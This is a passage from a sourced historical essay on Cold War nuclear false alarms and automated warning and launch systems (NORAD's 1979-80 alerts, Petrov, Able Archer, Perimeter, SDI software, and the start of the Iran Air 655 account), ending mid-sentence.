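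In two of the four cases, a sensor had detected a real object. The first was at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the West Coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the conference call. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon duty officer should "technically" have started a further conference, called NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense. The officer considered it but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had tracked a rocket body falling out of orbit.

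The officer was right, but his check was weaker than dual phenomenology, because a second radar might have tracked the same rocket body, whereas a satellite that detects burning motors should have found nothing. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. NORAD apparently meant that the radar was working properly, which was true but did not establish what the radar had found.

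The other case, in March 1980, involved several real missiles that the Soviet Union launched from the Kuril Islands as part of its troop training. The possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the conference ended after five minutes, once the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. By then SAC had changed its readiness, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had begun to roll. Two kinds of sensor could have confirmed this launch without determining where the missiles were going.

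The other two threat assessment conferences began with errors in NORAD's own equipment. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such faults might send out false data two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records before June 1980. By that estimate, the faults were rare compared with doubtful sensor reports, but they caused half of the threat assessment conferences.

### 9 November 1979

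On 9 November 1979, a simulated mass attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and NORAD's system automatically sent it to the other command posts. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to Carter in a memo reproduced in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

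The display was convincing because somebody had designed it to look like a Soviet attack. It showed an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015). The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. Several command posts saw the same attack, but this was not independent confirmation because all of them were looking at NORAD's output.

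The direct lines from the sensors exposed the error. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that could not have occurred in a real mass attack. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. Dual phenomenology worked well here to rule out an attack rather than confirm one, because both kinds of sensor should have detected a real attack and neither had.

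Brown told Carter that the conference had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD determined no attack was under way eight minutes after the data appeared. A headline on the Archive's 2020 collection also gives eight minutes but reports that NORAD concluded an attack *was* under way, which contradicts both other accounts and is probably a mistake.

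NORAD launched ten fighters, and the airborne command post took off without the president or the Secretary of Defense. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had a reason to reassure the president, but his account is specific and dates from the same month. The Union's description of the bomber crews also fits what SAC did the following June, so the Union may have combined two events.

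According to the Archive, NORAD was using software that simulated an attack to test the 427M computers, and the simulated data somehow passed into the regular warning display. The popular account, which Gulf News repeats, blames a war-game tape, and early press reports said that somebody had loaded it by mistake. A tape may well have been involved, since the State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had been transmitted by mistake, but there is no good evidence that somebody picked up the wrong one. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

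Whatever the immediate cause, NORAD was running a simulated attack on the system it used for real warning, much as the System Training Program had put practice raids on working radar screens in the 1950s. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer before the incident and that their superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alerts, NORAD got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million and was approved in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

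In the meantime, Brown told Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat. The rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with and warning everyone. Test data went out as real twice more the following March, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a computer at a new Pave Paws radar processed a simulated target as real. The next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. No forces reacted to either event. For the second test, NORAD had notified users 72 hours ahead, placed warning lights on the displays and kept a voice line open. These precautions did not prevent the error, but they made it easy to recognise.

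### 3 and 6 June 1980

The June alerts had a simpler technical cause. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a filler message to check its communication lines. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. An integrated circuit costing 46 cents, in the small computer that prepared these messages, apparently failed and began replacing zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and showed nothing wrong, and NORAD's staff could not see what the other posts were receiving.

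False missile counts had already appeared for about six seconds on 28 May, and NORAD had begun a technical investigation. The longer incident began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June. Brown gave Carter a chronology in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after first display | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | SAC's screen showed 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
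| Less than 2 | SAC ordered its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles attributed to BMEWS |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and the duty officer opened a display conference |
| Shortly after | The Pentagon's screen showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed, and the duty officer moved to a threat assessment conference |
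| 32 | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | SAC ended its alert |

SAC had telephoned NORAD about the first display, and NORAD had replied that it had no sign of any launch. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the figures differed widely between posts. In November the false data had shown a coherent attack, and only the lack of missiles on the sensors had indicated an error. Such an error would have been much harder to recognise in a system without direct lines to the sensors.

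SAC's crews later shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. The airborne command post at Andrews Air Force Base taxied into position, and the senior watch officer held it there, according to a White House fact sheet in the National Security Archive. Newspapers also reported that missile crews had gone on higher alert, but this is not in the official fact sheets. NORAD launched no fighters this time.

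NORAD's first repair was a program change meant to catch the error if it came back. On the afternoon of 6 June, engineers ran the system in the same configuration as before to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and the change failed to stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and crews again went to their aircraft and started engines. A display conference opened after two minutes, NORAD said it had no confidence in the data, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

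NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, but in doing so lost some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail. The investigators blamed the chip, but the evidence was not quite conclusive. In July Brown reported that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

The later repairs mattered more than replacing one chip. NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning with the numbers missing. Engineers added a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from a message's contents that shows whether they changed in transit. A new display let NORAD see what it was sending, and its commander now had to approve each warning before it went out. A permanent telephone link let the posts overrule a false display by voice. SAC also changed its duty officer's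 orders. He had been required to alert the bomber force at any sign of a missile attack, but now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors.

### The call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, who had served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, told the best-known story about these alerts. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom called again to say other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 commentary dates the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, puts it on 3 June 1980.

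The documents fit June better than November. The June alert began in the middle of the night, and its count of 200 submarine missiles and 2,020 land-based missiles is very close to Gates's 2,200. The November display showed about 1,400. Headlines on the Archive's 2020 collection also quote Odom on the June conference: "I monitored the call last night – eerie". A month after the November alert, Senator Hart asked NORAD why nobody had informed the president or the Secretary of Defense at the time.

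The date is still an inference, since none of these documents records the call. Gates also blamed exercise tapes, which belong to the November alert, so he or Brzezinski may have merged the two incidents. The suspense in Gates's account is harder to reconcile with the June chronology. By the time Odom could have joined a threat assessment conference, more than twelve minutes after the first display, the command posts had decided that the data were false. Either Odom was passing on numbers that the duty officers no longer believed, or the story became more dramatic as it was retold.

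### Checklists and human safeguards

Hart and Goldwater asked whether anyone could write a checklist for every possible scenario, and whether training taught controllers to balance following the list with using sound judgement. On 3 June SAC's controller had little room for judgement. NORAD told him it had no sign of an attack, but his instructions required him to alert the crews anyway.

Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained the reason for this rule to Carter. SAC had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air during the 1950s and 1960s. Once warning was good enough, the bombers could wait on the ground, but their crews then had to respond to any warning, however unlikely it later turned out to be. SAC now depended on the warning system for the survival of its bombers. It had also formally delegated a judgement, because a number on a screen was enough to require crews to start their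 engines. This was probably sensible for a small step that SAC could reverse in minutes, and less sensible once a direct line to the sensors made it possible to check the number first.

The Pacific Command's airborne command post is a better example of a checklist working badly. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening that type of conference also required the aircraft to prepare for take-off, whatever the participants concluded. It took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

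By contrast, the duty officer on 3 October 1979 had not called a conference that the procedure seemed to require. That spared senior officials a false alarm, but if the missile had been real, his hesitation would have used up much of the little time left. The two cases suggest that a checklist should include the evidence that would stop it, though they don't show that judgement is always better than a checklist.

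Hart and Goldwater also worried that a real attack might follow stray data while controllers were still looking for the fault. The conferences and alerts of 3 June lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than the flight of a land-based missile. Early that month, Brown too feared that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. He wrote that the faults had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious".

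In points he drafted a week later for answering questions, he was more confident. He wrote that a "semi-automated" system was necessary because missiles arrived so quickly, but that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater largely agreed, writing that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". These judgements are compatible, since an alert could alarm Moscow without bringing an American launch any closer. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, a defence of land-based missiles, relies on the senators' conclusion to reject stories of a near-war.

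Brown was right about what happened. Officers distrusted the false displays within minutes, which was the reverse of automation bias, and nobody took an irreversible step. But they could recognise the errors because engineers had given them direct lines to the sensors and the sensors were working, so his "human safeguards" were partly technical. A few correct judgements also cannot support a promise that people will catch every false alert, especially since none of these alerts happened during a confrontation between the superpowers.

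In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which the Archive summarises, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that if a false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension, officials might have launched bombers or done something more dangerous. (In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, faced a false alarm at a much tenser time.) Sagan saw the errors as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in complex systems, and as symptoms of deeper faults in the command system's design. He thought officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape and had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

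There is good evidence for much of Sagan's argument. The refusal to pay for a test computer, the misleading filler message and NORAD's inability to see its own output were all organisational or design failures. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained after the November alert of "complacency" about false alarms. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". But officials did learn something. The March precautions worked, NORAD kept its fighters on the ground in June, and the later repairs dealt with more than the chip. The evidence therefore supports Sagan's explanation of why errors kept happening better than it supports the claim that nobody corrected them.

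Bruce Blair was more concerned about what would follow a warning. Launch under attack means firing land-based missiles after detecting an enemy strike but before its warheads can destroy them. According to the Archive, Blair argued that this option weakened an older safeguard once it became part of American war planning in the late 1970s. That safeguard was the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had occurred. In Blair's later timetable, the president has only about seven minutes to deliberate. Launching in time also requires staff to prepare and practise each step beforehand, and the danger, on this view, is that a decision becomes another step in a rehearsed procedure.

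Odom, who worked in the White House, had a similar concern. *Follow-up Actions on Your SAC NORAD Trip* (Odom, 1978) listed the vulnerability of American command links and the rigidity of the nuclear war plan among the main problems. *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (Odom, June 1980) compared that plan to the German and Russian war plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. Odom wanted forces and command links that could survive a large attack, so that a president could choose when to respond instead of having to do so in the "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". He also opposed an option that may have been launch under attack, but censors removed its description, so this cannot be confirmed.

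The June alerts support Blair on one point. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to start their engines, a routine they had often practised, while the command post that analysed the warning data was reporting no attack. But starting the engines only protected the bombers, and senior leaders would have had to make many separate decisions before an attack. No false alarm reached a missile attack conference, so these events cannot show whether a president would have resisted a rehearsed launch procedure.

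## 1979 to 1991: Soviet warning computers and the semi-automatic launch system

Soviet leaders had even less time to respond to an attack than an American president. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top secret American review, estimated that Soviet radars in the 1970s gave about 13 minutes' warning of land-based missiles and 5 to 15 minutes' warning of missiles from submarines. By 1983 new radars and satellites had raised these figures to about 30 minutes and a little over 15. Late that year, however, NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that these would cut Moscow's warning to about 8 minutes. (The missile's range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources believed it could fly 2,500.)

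The Soviet Union tried to compensate by looking for signs of an attack long before any launch, partly with a computer. It also built satellites to detect a launch and prepared a way to retaliate if its leaders were killed.

### The KGB's model of the balance of power

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed a computer model of the "correlation of forces", the overall balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that it could not assess that balance without such a model. The model came into use in 1979 under the name VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it gained decisive superiority, so they expected the model to give strategic warning.

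The database held 40,000 weighted elements. The Advisory Board had not seen them, but its sources said they covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power, and the Politburo received monthly reports based on it.

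| Soviet power (United States = 100) | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: below this, the KGB and the military would tell leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

By 1984 the program's result was well below the level the KGB's experts considered safe, and the United States had not attacked. This should have made them doubt that Soviet weakness would invite an attack. But the program calculated only relative power, and the analysts had decided beforehand what a low number implied about American intentions, so a fall in Soviet currency reserves could presumably appear as a greater danger of nuclear war.

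A partly censored passage in the report mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the number falling below 40. The censor removed the words identifying who claimed this. The Advisory Board itself found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, or that the Politburo had prepared contingency plans based on its results. It suspected that Soviet leaders liked the model because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but it could not tell how much the model influenced them.

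The KGB's computing may also have been less advanced than these sources suggested. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's collection of translated East German files with commentary, quotes Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, as saying that Soviet plans for computers were in danger of "not getting implemented".

### RYAN and the demand for indicators

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. The KGB then began a worldwide effort, usually called RYAN, to find evidence of those preparations. Its officers abroad had to watch the places where Western leaders made nuclear decisions, check the supplies in blood banks and keep track of the heads of churches and banks. The Advisory Board's list also includes the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings.

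By 1986 the catalogue contained 292 indicators, some of them sensible. Schaefer and colleagues point out that the watchers had discovered the American president's airborne command posts. A sudden change in how those aircraft operated would be worth knowing about.

The reporting rules caused more trouble than the list. In February 1983 Moscow told its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Regular reports of nothing would have shown headquarters what normal looked like, but the London station sent alarmist reports to satisfy the demand. None of the political officers working on RYAN there believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken.

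Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, described a vicious circle. Officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, and headquarters, alarmed by the reports it had asked for, demanded more.

This could happen without anyone lying. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 292 indicators appears by chance in 5% of peaceful fortnights. A station that checked them all would find about 15 every fortnight. If it reported only those and left out the other 277, every report would look like a warning. If ten stations did the same, headquarters would receive about 150 warning signs from sources that seemed independent but were all using its questionnaire. To correct for this, headquarters would need to know how often each indicator appeared in peacetime.

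By August 1984 both services were worried about this problem. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, raised with Wolf "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators. Wolf added a note that they had to keep asking whether a development was really a crisis. The monthly reports nevertheless continued until April 1989.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. Parts of that year's exercise could have looked threatening. Staff tried out new release procedures, the scenario moved imaginary forces from normal readiness to general alert, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. According to the National Security Archive, 170 radio-silent flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe for the larger series of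 exercises that included Able Archer.

The Soviet response was unusual too. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. All flights except reconnaissance stopped from 4 to 10 November. On 8 or 9 November Moscow asked KGB stations in Western Europe to look for signs of an impending attack.

Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. In 1984 American intelligence dismissed their talk of war as propaganda. The Advisory Board later had "little doubt" that the Able Archer exercise had worried them, though it found it hard to gauge how much. A CIA study, *A Cold War Conundrum*, judged that the wider war scare was closer to genuine fear than to a performance. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that Warsaw Pact observers were calm about Able Archer and that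 RYAN was "nowhere near operational" then.

The East German files support Miles on RYAN. The KGB set up its coordinating division only in July 1984, and a month later the two services were still discussing how to organise the work. No RYAN report from November 1983 has been found, so nobody can check what the stations told Moscow about the exercise.

The dates also suggest that RYAN did not cause the alert. Soviet military preparations began on 20 October, and flights stopped several days before Moscow sent its telegrams. Commanders had apparently planned these precautions in advance. Soviet exercises had long assumed that NATO would begin an attack from a large training manoeuvre, so the precautions are consistent with real suspicion among the military. They are much weaker evidence that anyone in the Politburo was about to order a strike.

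The outcome also depended on the American response. According to The Conversation, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots chose not to react to warnings of the Soviet alert. The Advisory Board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them Soviet fears might be real.

### Oko and the false alarm of 26 September 1983

Six weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites had reported an American missile attack. The system, called Oko ("Eye"), had entered service in December 1982. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, counts seven working satellites at the time, on long elliptical orbits.

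Oko's satellites, like the American ones, looked for a missile's hot exhaust. They viewed it against the cold background of space. This required looking past the edge of the Earth at a shallow angle, because a view straight down would include warm ground and bright clouds. But in some positions, sunlight reflected from high clouds could resemble an exhaust plume. This explanation comes from bad.technology, a website about technical failures, which is not a strong source by itself. But it fits the official inquiry's reported finding, which Podvig cites, that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. It was just after midnight in Moscow and afternoon over the American missile fields, so the clouds there were in daylight.

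Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' command centre. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, describes a siren and a wall panel that lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer rated the detection as highly reliable. It then reported several more launches, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

Petrov's crew had to check the system and send an assessment to the command post of the early-warning army. They found no fault in the equipment or software. They could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not show the launches. This was probably their best evidence because the picture, though it came from the same satellites, had not passed through the algorithm that raised the alarm.

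Petrov reported that the alarm was false. His training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with just five, according to armscontrol.ru. He also thought a surprise attack unlikely, and he knew the system was new and prone to false alarms. Korducki adds that no radar had confirmed the launches. But if the radars gave only about 13 minutes' warning of a missile that flew for 30, they would have detected nothing for the first 17 minutes, so the lack of radar confirmation meant little at first. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles was sound for the attack he had trained for, but it would have been less reliable against a small strike on the leadership, which was one of Moscow's main fears.

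In Podvig's account, Petrov did inform his superiors. The computer had automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff, before he gave his assessment. Popular accounts often misdescribe what he did. The Conversation writes that he breached protocol by not informing his superiors, and NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* also describes him as resisting protocol.

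Petrov could not order or prevent a launch. The command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were above him in the chain of command. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, its duty officer would have called a conference with the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could have issued a preliminary command, which connects the system so that a launch order can pass through it but does not launch anything. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate. Podvig concludes that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

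Podvig's account is the most detailed, but he acknowledges that almost no documents are available and that he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The Advisory Board described a more hurried system, in which leaders might have at most ten minutes to decide after confirming an incoming attack. Podvig also accepts that the equipment would have allowed a launch on warning alone, so the leaders' restraint would have depended on their doctrine. Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war, but he gave his superiors a correct reason to distrust the computer, without knowing what they would do otherwise.

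Petrov received little thanks for it. He believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for a system that had been rushed into service. If he was right, other officers might have concluded that confirming an alarm was safer for them.

Soviet officers had some experience of doubting their equipment. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an alert order to about thirty missile command centres, and only one obeyed it. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his main computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command centre, and the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Test data reached NORAD's displays in a similar way the following year.

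Podvig thinks this history of unreliability helped, because operators learned to judge the wider situation as well as the signal. But it also created the risk that people might ignore a real attack, which had worried Harold Brown about NORAD's false alerts. The benefit would also fade as the equipment improved and crews had fewer reasons to question it.

### Perimeter

If leaders wait for nuclear explosions before they retaliate, the first explosions may kill them. The Soviet Union designed Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, to ensure that an order could still reach the missiles. The system suited the strategy the country had chosen around 1970, which was to retaliate with whatever survived an attack rather than launch on warning. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but this plan also required confirmed explosions first.

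Perimeter worked in the following order, as far as Podvig and the National Security Archive can establish:

1. The leaders issue the preliminary command, which also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.
2. The reserve post confirms that nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory.
3. It establishes that it has lost contact with the leaders and the General Staff's main command post.
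4. A small crew in a deep bunker launches command rockets, which carry radio transmitters and send the launch order directly to missiles in their silos.

The rockets bypass all intermediate command posts. Their designers presented a preliminary design in December 1975 and first launched one successfully on 26 December 1979, according to *System "Perimeter"*, an article on a military website. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* cites a retired Soviet colonel as saying that the whole system came into service in 1985.

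Sources differ on how automatic the launch system was. RAND calls it an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. That description could still fit a system with a crew, since the crew would act only after losing contact with those leaders. Podvig writes that no outsider knows how much freedom the crew had. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss a fully automatic mode, which leaders could have switched on in a crisis after warning the enemy. According to Podvig, the same documents show that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated that way.

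Its present status is also uncertain. IEEE Spectrum reported claims that Perimeter was still active and being upgraded, while the Archive was confident only that it may have operated into the early 1990s. Podvig expects that Russia's basic launch procedures have changed little since Soviet times, although its published doctrine has mentioned launching on warning since 2020. (Governments' present pledges to keep people in control of nuclear launches are a separate matter.)

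The main argument for Perimeter is that it gives leaders a reason to wait. Odom hoped that more durable command links would do the same for an American president. A leader who trusts that others can retaliate after his death can respond to a doubtful warning by giving the preliminary command, then find out whether the attack is real. Soviet planners also did not need most of their missiles to survive. Under the assumptions in one document that Podvig cites, only 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

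This benefit exists even if the enemy does not know about the system. But the system can deter a strike on the leadership only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet Union never explained its launch procedures to the United States.

The case against Perimeter is that it takes away the choice not to retaliate, which surviving leaders would still have. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have treated even a single nuclear explosion as an accident. A bunker crew would have much less information than those leaders and no political authority to decide against retaliation. The Archive recounts that Bruce Blair was uneasy about giving launch orders to so few people "with so much automation".

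The conditions are also less independent than they look. One explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, could satisfy the second condition and cut the communications that the third condition is meant to test. RAND treats a false attack indication from the system as one of three main routes to unintended nuclear war.

The preliminary command makes both arguments stronger. Leaders can issue it fairly readily because it launches nothing, and having issued it, they can afford to wait. But it also removes one of Perimeter's safeguards, so if they issue it during a false alarm, only the remaining conditions and the crew can prevent a launch. Perimeter still seems safer than asking a president to decide within minutes on sensor data alone, provided that a launch requires both an explosion and a human action. A fully automatic version would give leaders the same reason to wait, but it would have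 no crew to notice that the conditions had been met by mistake.

It is hard to tell whether Perimeter made Soviet leaders more patient. Between 1980 and 1985 the navy cut the launch notice for its missile submarines on duty from four hours to 20 minutes, which suggests that speed still mattered a great deal. But much of that change probably came before Perimeter entered service, and no known alarm has led the leaders to issue the preliminary command. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket triggered a Russian warning, and President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal for authorising a launch. Podvig doubts this, partly because some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the next day.

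## 1983 to 2005: missile defence and ship defence that must act in minutes or seconds

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed that the United States learn to shoot down Soviet missiles instead of relying only on the threat of retaliation. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), gave computers the task of battle management, which was harder than warning. They would have to track thousands of objects, assign a weapon to each and work out which had survived.

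The best time to hit a missile is the boost phase, while its engines are still burning, because the exhaust is easy to see and the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But for a long-range missile this phase lasts only about three to five minutes. In Blair's timetable, American warning crews could use most of that time to state how confident they were. Interception during boost therefore implied that the weapons would fire automatically.

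Leaders could have switched the system on in a crisis, much as Soviet leaders could issue a preliminary command. The computer would still have had to determine whether a launch was an attack. A mistake would have been less dangerous than automatic retaliation, because interceptors fired at a false alarm might have hit nothing, but they could have destroyed a peaceful Soviet space rocket.

### David Parnas and the software dispute

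In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, resigned from a panel advising the programme. In *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, Mohr (1985) reported Parnas's view that nobody could ever program the battle computers reliably, or assume they would work against a salvo of nuclear missiles.

Parnas was mainly concerned with how engineers come to trust a program. Large programs contain mistakes when they first enter service and become reliable as users find the mistakes and engineers correct them. SDI's programs would have had their first realistic test in a nuclear war. Designers could not know which decoys or tactics the Soviet Union would use, so a simulation would include only those they had thought of. A battle lasting minutes would also leave no time to correct mistakes. NORAD's first repair in June 1980 supports this argument, because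 its engineers did not learn that the repair had failed until the fault returned.

Some computer scientists thought Parnas had claimed too much. JMC, presumably the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, wrote in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but verification proves only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification describes the attack correctly. The radar at Thule, for example, may have worked exactly as designed when it reported the Moon as a missile attack. JMC's later draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), accused the critics of wishful thinking but acknowledged that the space programme had suffered system failures. Spacecraft are a limited comparison, because engineers can fly test missions and no enemy is trying to confuse the computer.

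The programme's official answer came from the Eastport Study Group (1986), a panel from industry, government and universities. It concluded that the necessary computers and software were within reach, and it favoured a looser design in which groups of weapons could fight with little central coordination. Engineers could then test one group and estimate how a large number of groups would perform together. This was a better reply because it changed the system to make testing easier. But the estimate would hold only if the groups failed independently, and a decoy that fooled one group could fool every other group that used the same program.

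Both sides agreed that the programme needed to settle its overall design before anyone wrote the software, and that it needed a national test facility. Their main disagreement was about how good the defence had to be. Parnas's argument is very strong against a shield that has to stop almost every warhead at the first attempt. It is weaker against a defence meant only to make an attack less certain of success, which could be useful even if it sometimes failed. The United States never built the system, so the dispute was never settled. (Golden Dome, an American missile defence programme announced in 2025, has revived the idea of interceptors in space.)

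Armed forces used computers in combat to defend ships and troops at much shorter range, and two of these systems shot down aircraft that posed no threat.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that could track many targets at once and fire at them quickly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what its crew remembered.

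The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, by mistake, and commanders had since received clearer authority to fire first if they saw hostile intent. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and intelligence had warned of trouble around the 4 July weekend. That morning the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its two main guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment to the floor of the combat information centre.

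Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, and climbed towards Dubai on its normal route.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | A new aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a code that civil and military aircraft both use | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, climbing through 6,160 feet, same code | A military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
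| 06:51 | 29 miles away at 7,000 feet | An F-14, which the ship would engage at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:53 | 16 miles away at 11,230 feet, still climbing | Soon afterwards, falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 10 miles away at 12,950 feet and 385 knots | In the ship's later report, 7,800 feet and descending at 445 knots |

The F-14 report began with a real signal that probably came from another aircraft. Ships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query, which a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area his equipment was querying did not move with it and stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The supervisor attached that code to the airliner, although the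 main Aegis computer never did, and announced a possible F-14 to everyone on the circuit.

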